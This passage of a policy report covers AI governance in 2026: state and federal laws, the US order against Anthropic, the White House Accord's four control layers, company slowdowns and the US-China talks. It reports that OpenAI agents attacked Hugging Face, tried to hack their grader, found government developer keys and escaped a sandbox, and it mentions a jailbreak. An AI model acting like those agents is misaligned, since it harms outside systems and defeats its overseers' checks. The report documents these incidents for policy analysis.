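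California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which makes SB 53 more relevant to recursive self-improvement than most AI laws. The law requires each company to follow its plan but lets the company decide what the plan allows.

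New York came closer to a ban. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing any frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that dropped the ban and made the law similar to California's, but with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents.

For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum European fine is $600 million. A $1 million fine in California would hardly affect that company's decisions, so the state law depends mostly on publicity and on the whistleblowers it protects.

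**China** requires companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a service that could influence opinion. The European and Californian rules include no such state check before release. But the assessment mainly covers political content and other unlawful output, and the measures exempt AI that a company develops without offering it to the public.

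### From repeal to voluntary testing in Washington

At first, President Trump removed federal requirements. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, he revoked Biden's order on AI, which had required developers to give the government the results of safety tests. His administration considered that requirement too burdensome (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). In December 2025, a separate order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House (2026) also proposed a *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which was still a proposal in July 2026.

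Officials then began to worry about the hacking abilities of new models, especially Anthropic's Mythos. On 5 May 2026 the administration announced that several leading developers had agreed to let the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examine their models before release. According to the accounting firm EY, the White House had shelved an earlier draft order on such tests because officials and companies feared it would hold back innovation.

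Trump signed a new version of the order on 2 June without a public ceremony, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. The order told agencies to design a system for companies to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' early access to powerful models, and it ruled out any mandatory federal licence for releasing a model.

### The order against Anthropic

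Ten days later, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a letter, received on 12 June, ordering the company to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The two models had the same underlying abilities, but Fable had more safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos was available only to selected organisations. Blocking access from abroad would not have been enough to comply, so Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

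The government never published the order. A US official confirmed that it came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The most likely legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. That law lets the department notify a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to makers of chips and chip equipment that sell to China. American export law can also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, which would explain why the order covered people there. Just Security called the order's breadth unprecedented.

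The letter didn't explain the danger in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. As far as the company could tell, the jailbreak consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

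Officials blamed Anthropic's behaviour as well as its model. One told FOX Business that the company had responded so badly to the problem that the government lost trust in it (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Relations were already bad. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Some observers therefore suspected that the government was singling Anthropic out. Outsiders have not seen the order or the evidence, so it is hard to tell how much the decision had to do with safety.

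In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after the letter, and customers began to get Fable back the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised in return to give federal testers its frontier models before release and to assign research teams to the government's concerns. The company also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

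### The limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6

Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved users at first. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

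OpenAI agreed and opened the model to about 20 companies on 26 June. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), it had expected to stagger the release but not to need government approval for each customer. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who defend computer systems and from others.

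The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model further, while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July OpenAI announced that it would release the model to the public on 9 July. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a source said the government had approved the release, but a White House official said that no permission was needed and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies".

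| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna |
| Form of the restriction | Binding export order after release | Request before release |
| Users during the restriction | None at first, then over 100 American organisations for Mythos | About 20 companies at first |
| Dates | 12 to 30 June | 26 June to 9 July |
| Length | 18 days | 13 days |
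| Training of new models | Could continue | Could continue |

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, said the United States now had an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. That description was reasonable, despite what the June order said about licences. Anthropic relied on federal contracts and was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had strong reasons to avoid another fight with the government, even when it was legally free to refuse. The company had argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Without published criteria, a company can't know what will get its model withdrawn, and other countries can't tell whether the government is acting for safety reasons or because of a quarrel with the company.

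### How quickly a state can act

One letter took a product away from hundreds of millions of people in an evening, but legislation takes far longer. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than five years before it could fine the developer of a large model. New York's law will take effect about 18 months after the legislature first passed it. If superintelligence follows AGI by only several months, a government that starts writing a law when AGI arrives will probably finish too late, but it could issue an emergency order in time.

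But the June order was a fairly easy case. The Commerce Department already had the legal power and had to deal with only one American company, which ran the models on servers it controlled. Nobody could have recalled a model whose weights were already on the internet. Export controls govern who receives a technology, so an order to stop training would probably need a different legal basis. As a side effect, the ban on Anthropic's foreign employees may have slowed research a little, because the company's staff rely on Claude for most of their code.

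A ban on training would also cost a company more than a two- or three-week delay. Anthropic and OpenAI cooperated while expecting to get their products back soon. A company told to stop for years would have much more reason to go to court, and its investors would have more reason to lobby.

The government was much slower to establish whether the danger justified the order. It acted on evidence that Anthropic considered trivial, then took 18 days to settle on terms. An emergency halt at AGI would raise harder questions, such as whether a model was hiding its abilities. A mistaken halt could also make officials reluctant to order another. The early-access agreements may matter more than the restrictions, because they let government testers study a model before anyone has to decide what to do about it.

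### The White House Accord

By September the concern had spread from hackers using AI to AI systems that broke into computers on their own. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which models under test reached systems outside their test environments. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Despite its name, the accord covers current frontier models.

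The companies agreed to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers and are meant to prevent unintended hacking.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
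3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord is voluntary and creates no laws or regulations, though it mentions that they might eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". By then some AI companies were proposing to slow development, which the accord doesn't call for.

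Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to carry out the administration's AI policy. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs it. The force adopted its charter on 15 October 2026 and gave itself 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the force would build a system for companies to report hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems. It also commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers, with "model control and accountability" among the topics. Members didn't discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

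The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force and the six companies agreed on some. Stan (2026) listed them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| By the end of | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan and timetable for its technical controls |
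| January 2027 | Bring minimum standards for the controls into force, and try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping the accord |

The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. If an audit took 11 weeks, as METR's study of Anthropic did, one that began on 31 December would end in mid-March, six weeks after the board committee was supposed to review the results. The auditors would also start a month before the minimum standards were due. The companies choose their own auditors, and the accord doesn't require them to stop training if an audit goes badly.

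Companies had kept only about half of their earlier voluntary commitments to the White House, which is a reason to be cautious about the new ones. But the new commitments are more specific, and outsiders can easily see whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31. If the auditors get the kind of access METR had, they could also give governments a better idea of how close each company is to automating its own research.

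### Trump's position in the autumn

Trump's language changed several times in about two months. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...*, 2026). Two weeks later, at the signing of the accord, he praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He was also considering a ten-person board to police AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

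In early November, Trump told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*). On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, 2026).

Trump's actions were more consistent than his words. His administration intervened when it saw a specific threat to national security, and otherwise left safety to the companies. It pulled Fable from the market three months before Trump dismissed the idea of extinction as a hoax. A president can therefore impose a drastic restriction without accepting the argument about superintelligence, but that restriction is likely to end once the specific problem seems fixed.

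The companies also have political influence. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. Nobody has shown that the donations changed any decision. But Dickens expected heavy lobbying against a pause, and the donations came well before AI could replace most workers.

### Public opinion

American voters are more worried about AI than their government is. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17–20 September, 73% worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent AI from causing serious harm to society, and 55% said it would be good to slow AI development. In October, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were somewhat or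 very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026).

These results support Grace's claim that the public already dislikes AI, but they don't show majority support for a pause at any particular level of capability. The 18-point gap between worrying about the companies and wanting slower development suggests that many worried people would prefer stricter safety measures to a slowdown. People who tell pollsters they want slower development might also change their minds if China didn't slow down or their pensions lost value. Polls measure what people think about AI when asked, which may have little effect on how they vote.

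### What the midterm elections change

The elections of 3 November 2026 gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January 2027. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Yet AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), an analysis by the publication Transformer. Campaign groups that favoured AI safety did well and industry-funded ones did poorly, which may matter to politicians who had feared the industry's money.

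The new majorities can investigate without the president's consent. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expected hearings and subpoenas, which could reveal internal safety warnings or the reasoning behind the June orders. Congress is also less likely to override state laws such as SB 53 without replacing them with something at least as strong.

Passing a strong federal law is harder. Transformer wrote that it had become much more likely, but Trump can veto it until his term ends in January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Lifland and colleagues expected AI able to replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. If they are right, any earlier federal limit on development needs either Trump's signature or many Republican votes. The most plausible route is probably another serious incident, or a bill that makes the accord's four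 layers legal duties, which Trump would find hard to call robust regulation because he signed the accord himself.

### How the prediction of light regulation has fared

The prediction that governments would not restrict development until AI reached human level has been right so far. The major laws let companies train models of any size, and the US government did not order Anthropic or OpenAI to stop training even when it was worried enough to block their products. Laws now commonly include computing thresholds, but companies that cross them mainly have to test, report and keep records.

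Governments have been more willing to control releases. China has required approval in practice since 2023, the EU can order a recall, and the United States improvised something close to a licensing system within weeks of ruling one out. By June 2026, governments were intervening with AI companies before AGI had arrived.

It is still unknown whether governments will impose firm controls when AI reaches AGI, and the American experience gives only modest support for expecting them to. American officials responded to hacking, a specific danger they already understood, before AI matched people in general. They may respond just as quickly to a model that can help make a biological weapon. They might not react the same way to AGI if it first appears as a system that does ordinary office work very well, especially since there is no agreed test for AGI.

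Most of the existing controls also apply at the wrong stage to stop superintelligence, because a company that reached AGI could keep it off the market and use it to design a successor. China's registration rules would not apply, and the EU Act might not either. An export order like the one in June would affect only the company's foreign staff, and California would rely on the company's own account of the risks.

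## June to December 2026: AI companies propose and begin to slow down

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI proposed limits on development itself, and halted or postponed some of their own training.

### Anthropic's call for the option to pause

*When AI builds itself*, a June report by Favaro and Clark at Anthropic, described several tests of Claude as a researcher. In one, Claude had to speed up code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 it made the code about three times as fast on average, and by April 2026 about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

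In another test, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

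Anthropic also qualified its finding that Claude chose a better next step than human researchers 64% of the time. That comparison covered only moments when the researcher had taken a wrong turn. When the researcher had already chosen well, Claude's suggestion was better only about 20% of the time. So there is much stronger evidence that AI can carry out experiments than that it can decide which ones to run.

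Favaro and Clark thought the world would benefit from being able to slow frontier development or stop it for a while, so that safety research and society could catch up. Quartz (2026) reported that Clark told CNN the car he was driving had a gas pedal but no brake.

Anthropic expected to join a pause if other developers at or near the frontier also stopped and everyone could verify it. Several well-funded companies in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions and agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and a developer that secretly continued could take the lead. Anthropic could have stopped alone immediately, but it thought this would mainly change which company led.

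In the report, Anthropic asked for the means to pause, not a pause, although Fortune (2026) described it as urging an industry-wide pause. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that the company had reportedly filed for a stock-market listing days before the report, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. A warning that Claude may soon build its own successor is also good advertising for Claude. But METR later found independent evidence that Anthropic's research had sped up, so the warning wasn't only advertising.

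OpenAI published a report on the same day, arguing that democratic governments should set the rules rather than private companies acting alone. Anthropic's plan would need governments too, since companies can't inspect each other's data centres abroad or compel a rival to join. The two positions differ in what a company does before governments act, because one that leaves the rules to governments can continue at full speed until then. Two days before OpenAI's report, Trump had signed an order that ruled out mandatory licences.

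The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, considered the report arguably more important than the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic the following week. It also mentioned reports that Anthropic had placed about six engineers with the National Security Agency to conduct offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran. This is a reason to doubt that the race will slow, because a government that uses frontier models against its rivals wants better ones, and China is unlikely to see a company that helps with such operations as a neutral sponsor of a pause.

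### OpenAI's halts in training

OpenAI was the first to stop, because of accidents. In July it disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, an AI start-up, and it halted development of its models, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated test environment.

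Employees also pressed for a slower pace. By 28 July, 1,134 people at frontier AI companies had signed a public statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to a copy of the list kept by akrolsmir (2026). Nearly a quarter signed anonymously.

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. In one case they found developer keys for Department of Education data, though they collected only public information. In another they took freely available material from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. Hours later, OpenAI paused training of its latest models. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and expected to pause again as other problems emerged.

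These halts show that even a warning shot that does little damage can stop training. They also fit Grace's argument that pausing once makes it easier to pause again, although two halts at one company are little evidence. OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and which safeguards were enough, so outsiders could learn little from the halts about what it would do if stopping set the company back much more.

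### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors.

His second reason was the attack on Hugging Face. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. The agents had also tried to hack the system that graded their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He wanted every frontier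 company to act as if the incident had been its own.

Amodei still thought slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He called current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". He expected researchers could greatly reduce the danger if a slowdown gained them even a year or two before models reached critical levels of capability.

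This resembles the 2023 argument for a "surgical" pause, except that Amodei thought the useful moment had already arrived. If he is right, much of the safety windfall that Bostrom expected from AGI is already available.

Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
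2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The evaluators, from organisations such as METR, would check that the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both how it trained its models and the finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

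Embedded evaluators could check things that satellites and power meters can't detect, such as whether a company is using a new model for forbidden research. But the public would see only what the company let the evaluators publish, as with METR's October report, and a company can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement. The accord that Trump and six companies signed later in September relies on outside auditors for much the same purpose.

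Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in September that the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading companies, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). In public he backed safety evaluations, independent auditing and shared standards, but said that pacing did not mean stopping, Kanchwala reported in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He also worried that a few organisations might end up controlling powerful AI. Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", Condon reported.

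Nobody had defined pacing precisely enough to put it into law. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguished pacing, which means choosing how fast progress goes, from a pause, which halts progress and later restarts it, perhaps from a worse position. He expected governments to try pacing soon, and warned that they would turn to a flawed version if nobody had worked out a better one. Vagueness helped the idea spread, as it had helped the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, but it also let people support pacing without accepting any particular limit.

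### The antitrust question

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, and a joint slowdown could look like such an agreement. Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, but Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

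The subscribers will probably need evidence that the companies promised each other something, because executives' statements that they favour a slowdown don't alone amount to an agreement. Even if the companies did agree, a good safety reason might not make the agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger public safety.

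A law that imposed the same limit on every company would avoid this problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of following an agreement among themselves. In November, most of the antitrust experts questioned by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Guidance might make safety talks less risky, but companies would probably still hesitate to agree on a shared halt. Until the law is clearer, a company's safest legal option is to slow down on its own, which does the least to slow the industry.

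### The November proposals

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for American legislation. Most of the detail comes from quotations in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) and *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

| Principle | What the law would require |
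|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment each time a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and public disclosure of serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Mandatory tests by government agencies or organisations they license |
| Embedded evaluators | Access similar to an employee's, at every frontier company |
| A speed limit | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model may help improve its successors |
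| Pacing the frontier | A block on training or deploying models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security |

A qualified agency could make the wait much longer. The government could also block a company from using a model internally, through a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Anthropic had good reason to want such a process after the unpublished order in June.

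These rules would cover much of what existing law leaves out, because they would apply while a company is training a model or using it privately. Amodei wanted them to be a minimum that states could exceed, and he wanted it to remain possible to sue companies that complied for harm they caused carelessly. He wrote that pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Yet his fifth principle would require a pause in some cases, much like the conditional pause of the 2023 debate.

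Anthropic itself postponed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety projects (Rojas 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to improve its models' alignment and protect them better from theft. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, according to *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal 2026).

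Anthropic will try a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, and the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The company is also pausing the release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

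| What Anthropic stopped or postponed | What continued |
|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next frontier model, until January at the earliest | Other research on making AI more capable |
| General release of new advanced models | Access to the Claude models already on sale |
| Use of each new frontier model in capability research for its first 14 days | Use of older models in that research, and of the new model for other work |

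### How much a waiting period slows development

A 14-day wait does not stop development for 14 days, because researchers can carry on with the previous model. Suppose that progress is k times as fast with the new model as with the previous one. In a wait of w days, researchers then get through work that would have taken w/k days with the new model. The delay is

w × (1 − 1/k)

If the new model makes progress 1.5 times as fast, a 14-day wait delays progress by 4.7 days and a 90-day wait delays it by 30. The table shows how long a generation would take with a wait if it would take 90 days without one.

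| Speed with the new model, compared with the last | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 93 days | 102 days | 108 days |
| 1.5 times | 95 days | 110 days | 120 days |
| 2 times | 97 days | 120 days | 135 days |

In the middle row, four generations would take about 19 days longer with the 14-day wait and four months longer with the 90-day wait. The figures in the bottom row are probably too high for now. METR found that Anthropic's overall pace had roughly doubled compared with earlier years, so a single model that doubled it again would be exceptional.

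A fixed wait matters more as generations get shorter, so it would have the most effect during a fast takeoff, when people most need the time. If a generation took only 30 days, a 14-day wait would lengthen it by about 16% in the middle case. With a 90-day wait, the company would finish the next model in 45 days, before it could use the last one for research, and every improvement would take at least 90 days to feed back into the work.

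Lifland used a more detailed model of AI progress to estimate how much each measure would delay two of the AI Futures Project's milestones:

| Measure | Delay to a Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are median estimates, and Lifland described the uncertainty as high. They also assume that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. A real law might not cover every small improvement. Amodei's version covers models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could produce a series of slightly better models without any of them being covered. Anthropic decides for itself which of its models advance the frontier enough for the 14-day rule to apply.

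The postponed training run matters less than the 14-day wait. In Lifland's model, postponing the run delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought the true figure was a little higher. Research continues in the meantime, so the run can start in January with better methods than it would have had in November.

Lifland estimates that even the proposed legal wait of 60 to 90 days would gain at most about five months, well short of the year or two Amodei hoped for in September. The other principles could add more time, especially the power to block a model, but that power would help only if officials used it.

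The wait also gives safety researchers time to study a new model before it starts helping to build the next. In Bostrom's model, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year in the first months after AGI arrives. At that rate, a 14-day wait would remove less than 5% of the risk and a 90-day wait about a quarter. The rate is an assumption, but the comparison suggests that a 14-day wait would serve mostly as practice, which Lifland also saw as a benefit.

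### OpenAI's proposed limit on superintelligence

Later the same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed a different kind of limit, on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limit could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future to it.

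OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between ten equally likely next pieces of text, so a lower score is better. Perplexity is precise and takes little compute to measure, and OpenAI had already published its own scores.

Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, seems a poor trigger on its own. Later training can make a model much better at research or hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Companies would also have to test their models on the same secret text, since a model that had seen the text in training would score too well. The limit is meant to compare models with people, and perplexity gives no obvious way to do that. OpenAI did say that the first threshold should depend on whether people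 can still monitor what models do, which is closer to the real concern but much harder to measure.

Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. OpenAI's 2023 proposal for an international authority left the same gaps. But OpenAI now goes further in one respect, by accepting that developers might have to stop at some level of capability until they can justify going on.

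### Pressure from investors and rivals

Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after its shares began trading. Ortutay reported that the company had raised $81 billion in the largest stock-market listing on record. The delay was an early test of whether going public makes it harder for a company to pause.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, wrote that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading after it announced the delay. They had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before. One morning's trading is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay, and a delay of six weeks barely affects the company's sales. Shareholders may also have thought that caution made another government order less likely. Their reaction to a halt of several years could be very different.

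OpenAI said that its September halt had come "at a real competitive cost", and argued that shared rules were needed to keep careful companies from falling behind. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that both companies had acknowledged such costs. The steps companies have taken alone are about as small as the 2013 race model would predict for a leader with a narrow lead.

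### Why critics find the steps too weak

Amodei defends Anthropic's place at the frontier with what he calls a "race to the top". He argues that a leading company that adopts good safety practices attracts staff and customers, so its rivals copy the practices. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, and that a company can set a good example without leading.

Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic was drawing its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to be safe, and that its idea of the "top" was still "woefully inadequate". Amodei admits that a company can lead by example from second place, which strengthens this criticism. If safety practices spread nearly as well from second place as from first, Anthropic could slow down more than it has and keep much of its influence.

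Lifland supported the first three principles and was optimistic about waiting periods, but objected to deciding case by case whether a company's safety work was good enough. He thought the science of assessing risk was too immature, so officials would face disputed judgements each time. He preferred to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap would slow progress without anyone having to show that a particular model was dangerous, and inspectors could check compliance against a numerical limit.

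The November steps hardly count as a pause at human level. Anthropic continued to make AI more capable and has not committed to stopping at any specific level of capability. OpenAI came closer to a pause in September, when it stopped training its latest models, but the halt ended on the company's own terms. The two companies have slowed parts of their work a little while AI still falls short of the strictest definitions of AGI. They did so earlier than many people expected from companies in a race, but slowed much less than most supporters of a pause want.

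Amodei and Lifland disagree most about how much time safety requires. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and in September he hoped for a year or two to reduce them. Lifland thinks reducing them that far will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore wanted to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement, resuming only if China seemed determined to race regardless.

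## September to December 2026: what the United States and China have agreed

The international deal that Lifland wants would probably have to come from the talks on AI that the United States and China began in September 2026. The two governments have agreed to keep talking and to warn each other about serious incidents. The American side says they have also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. They have not agreed to limit AI development.

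### The talks before the summit

Trump visited Xi Jinping in Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and the two leaders announced a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability". Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts and concluded that they meant different things by the phrase, with Washington presenting a set of deals and Beijing a doctrine. Fudan University (2026) thought the summit had helped give talks on AI a more practical framework, and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

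The American side of the talks is led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. On the weekend before Xi's return visit in September, he met Vice-Premier He Lifeng, and they agreed to create a formal dialogue on AI. China's commerce ministry called their meeting the first dialogue on AI within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). (American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden.)

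The *Hong Kong Economic Journal* (2026) reported that Bessent told CNBC he wanted common ground on AI agents that escape control and on dangerous non-state groups. He blamed the attack on Hugging Face on OpenAI's management rather than on a swarm of agents, and said that AI companies could slow down whenever they liked. This suggests he saw the pace of development as the companies' responsibility, which may explain why the talks didn't cover it.

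Using the trade talks had some advantages, since senior officials were already meeting regularly and each side had something to offer the other. But AI safety could become one more item to trade for lower tariffs, and a quarrel over trade could interrupt the talks when the two countries most needed them. Trade officials would also need help from technical experts and the military to negotiate inspections.

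### Two versions of the September agreement

Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. Each government then published its own list of results. The White House's list is *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' list is *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI side by side.

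| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Whether it exists yet | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Emergency contact | A communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI incidents |

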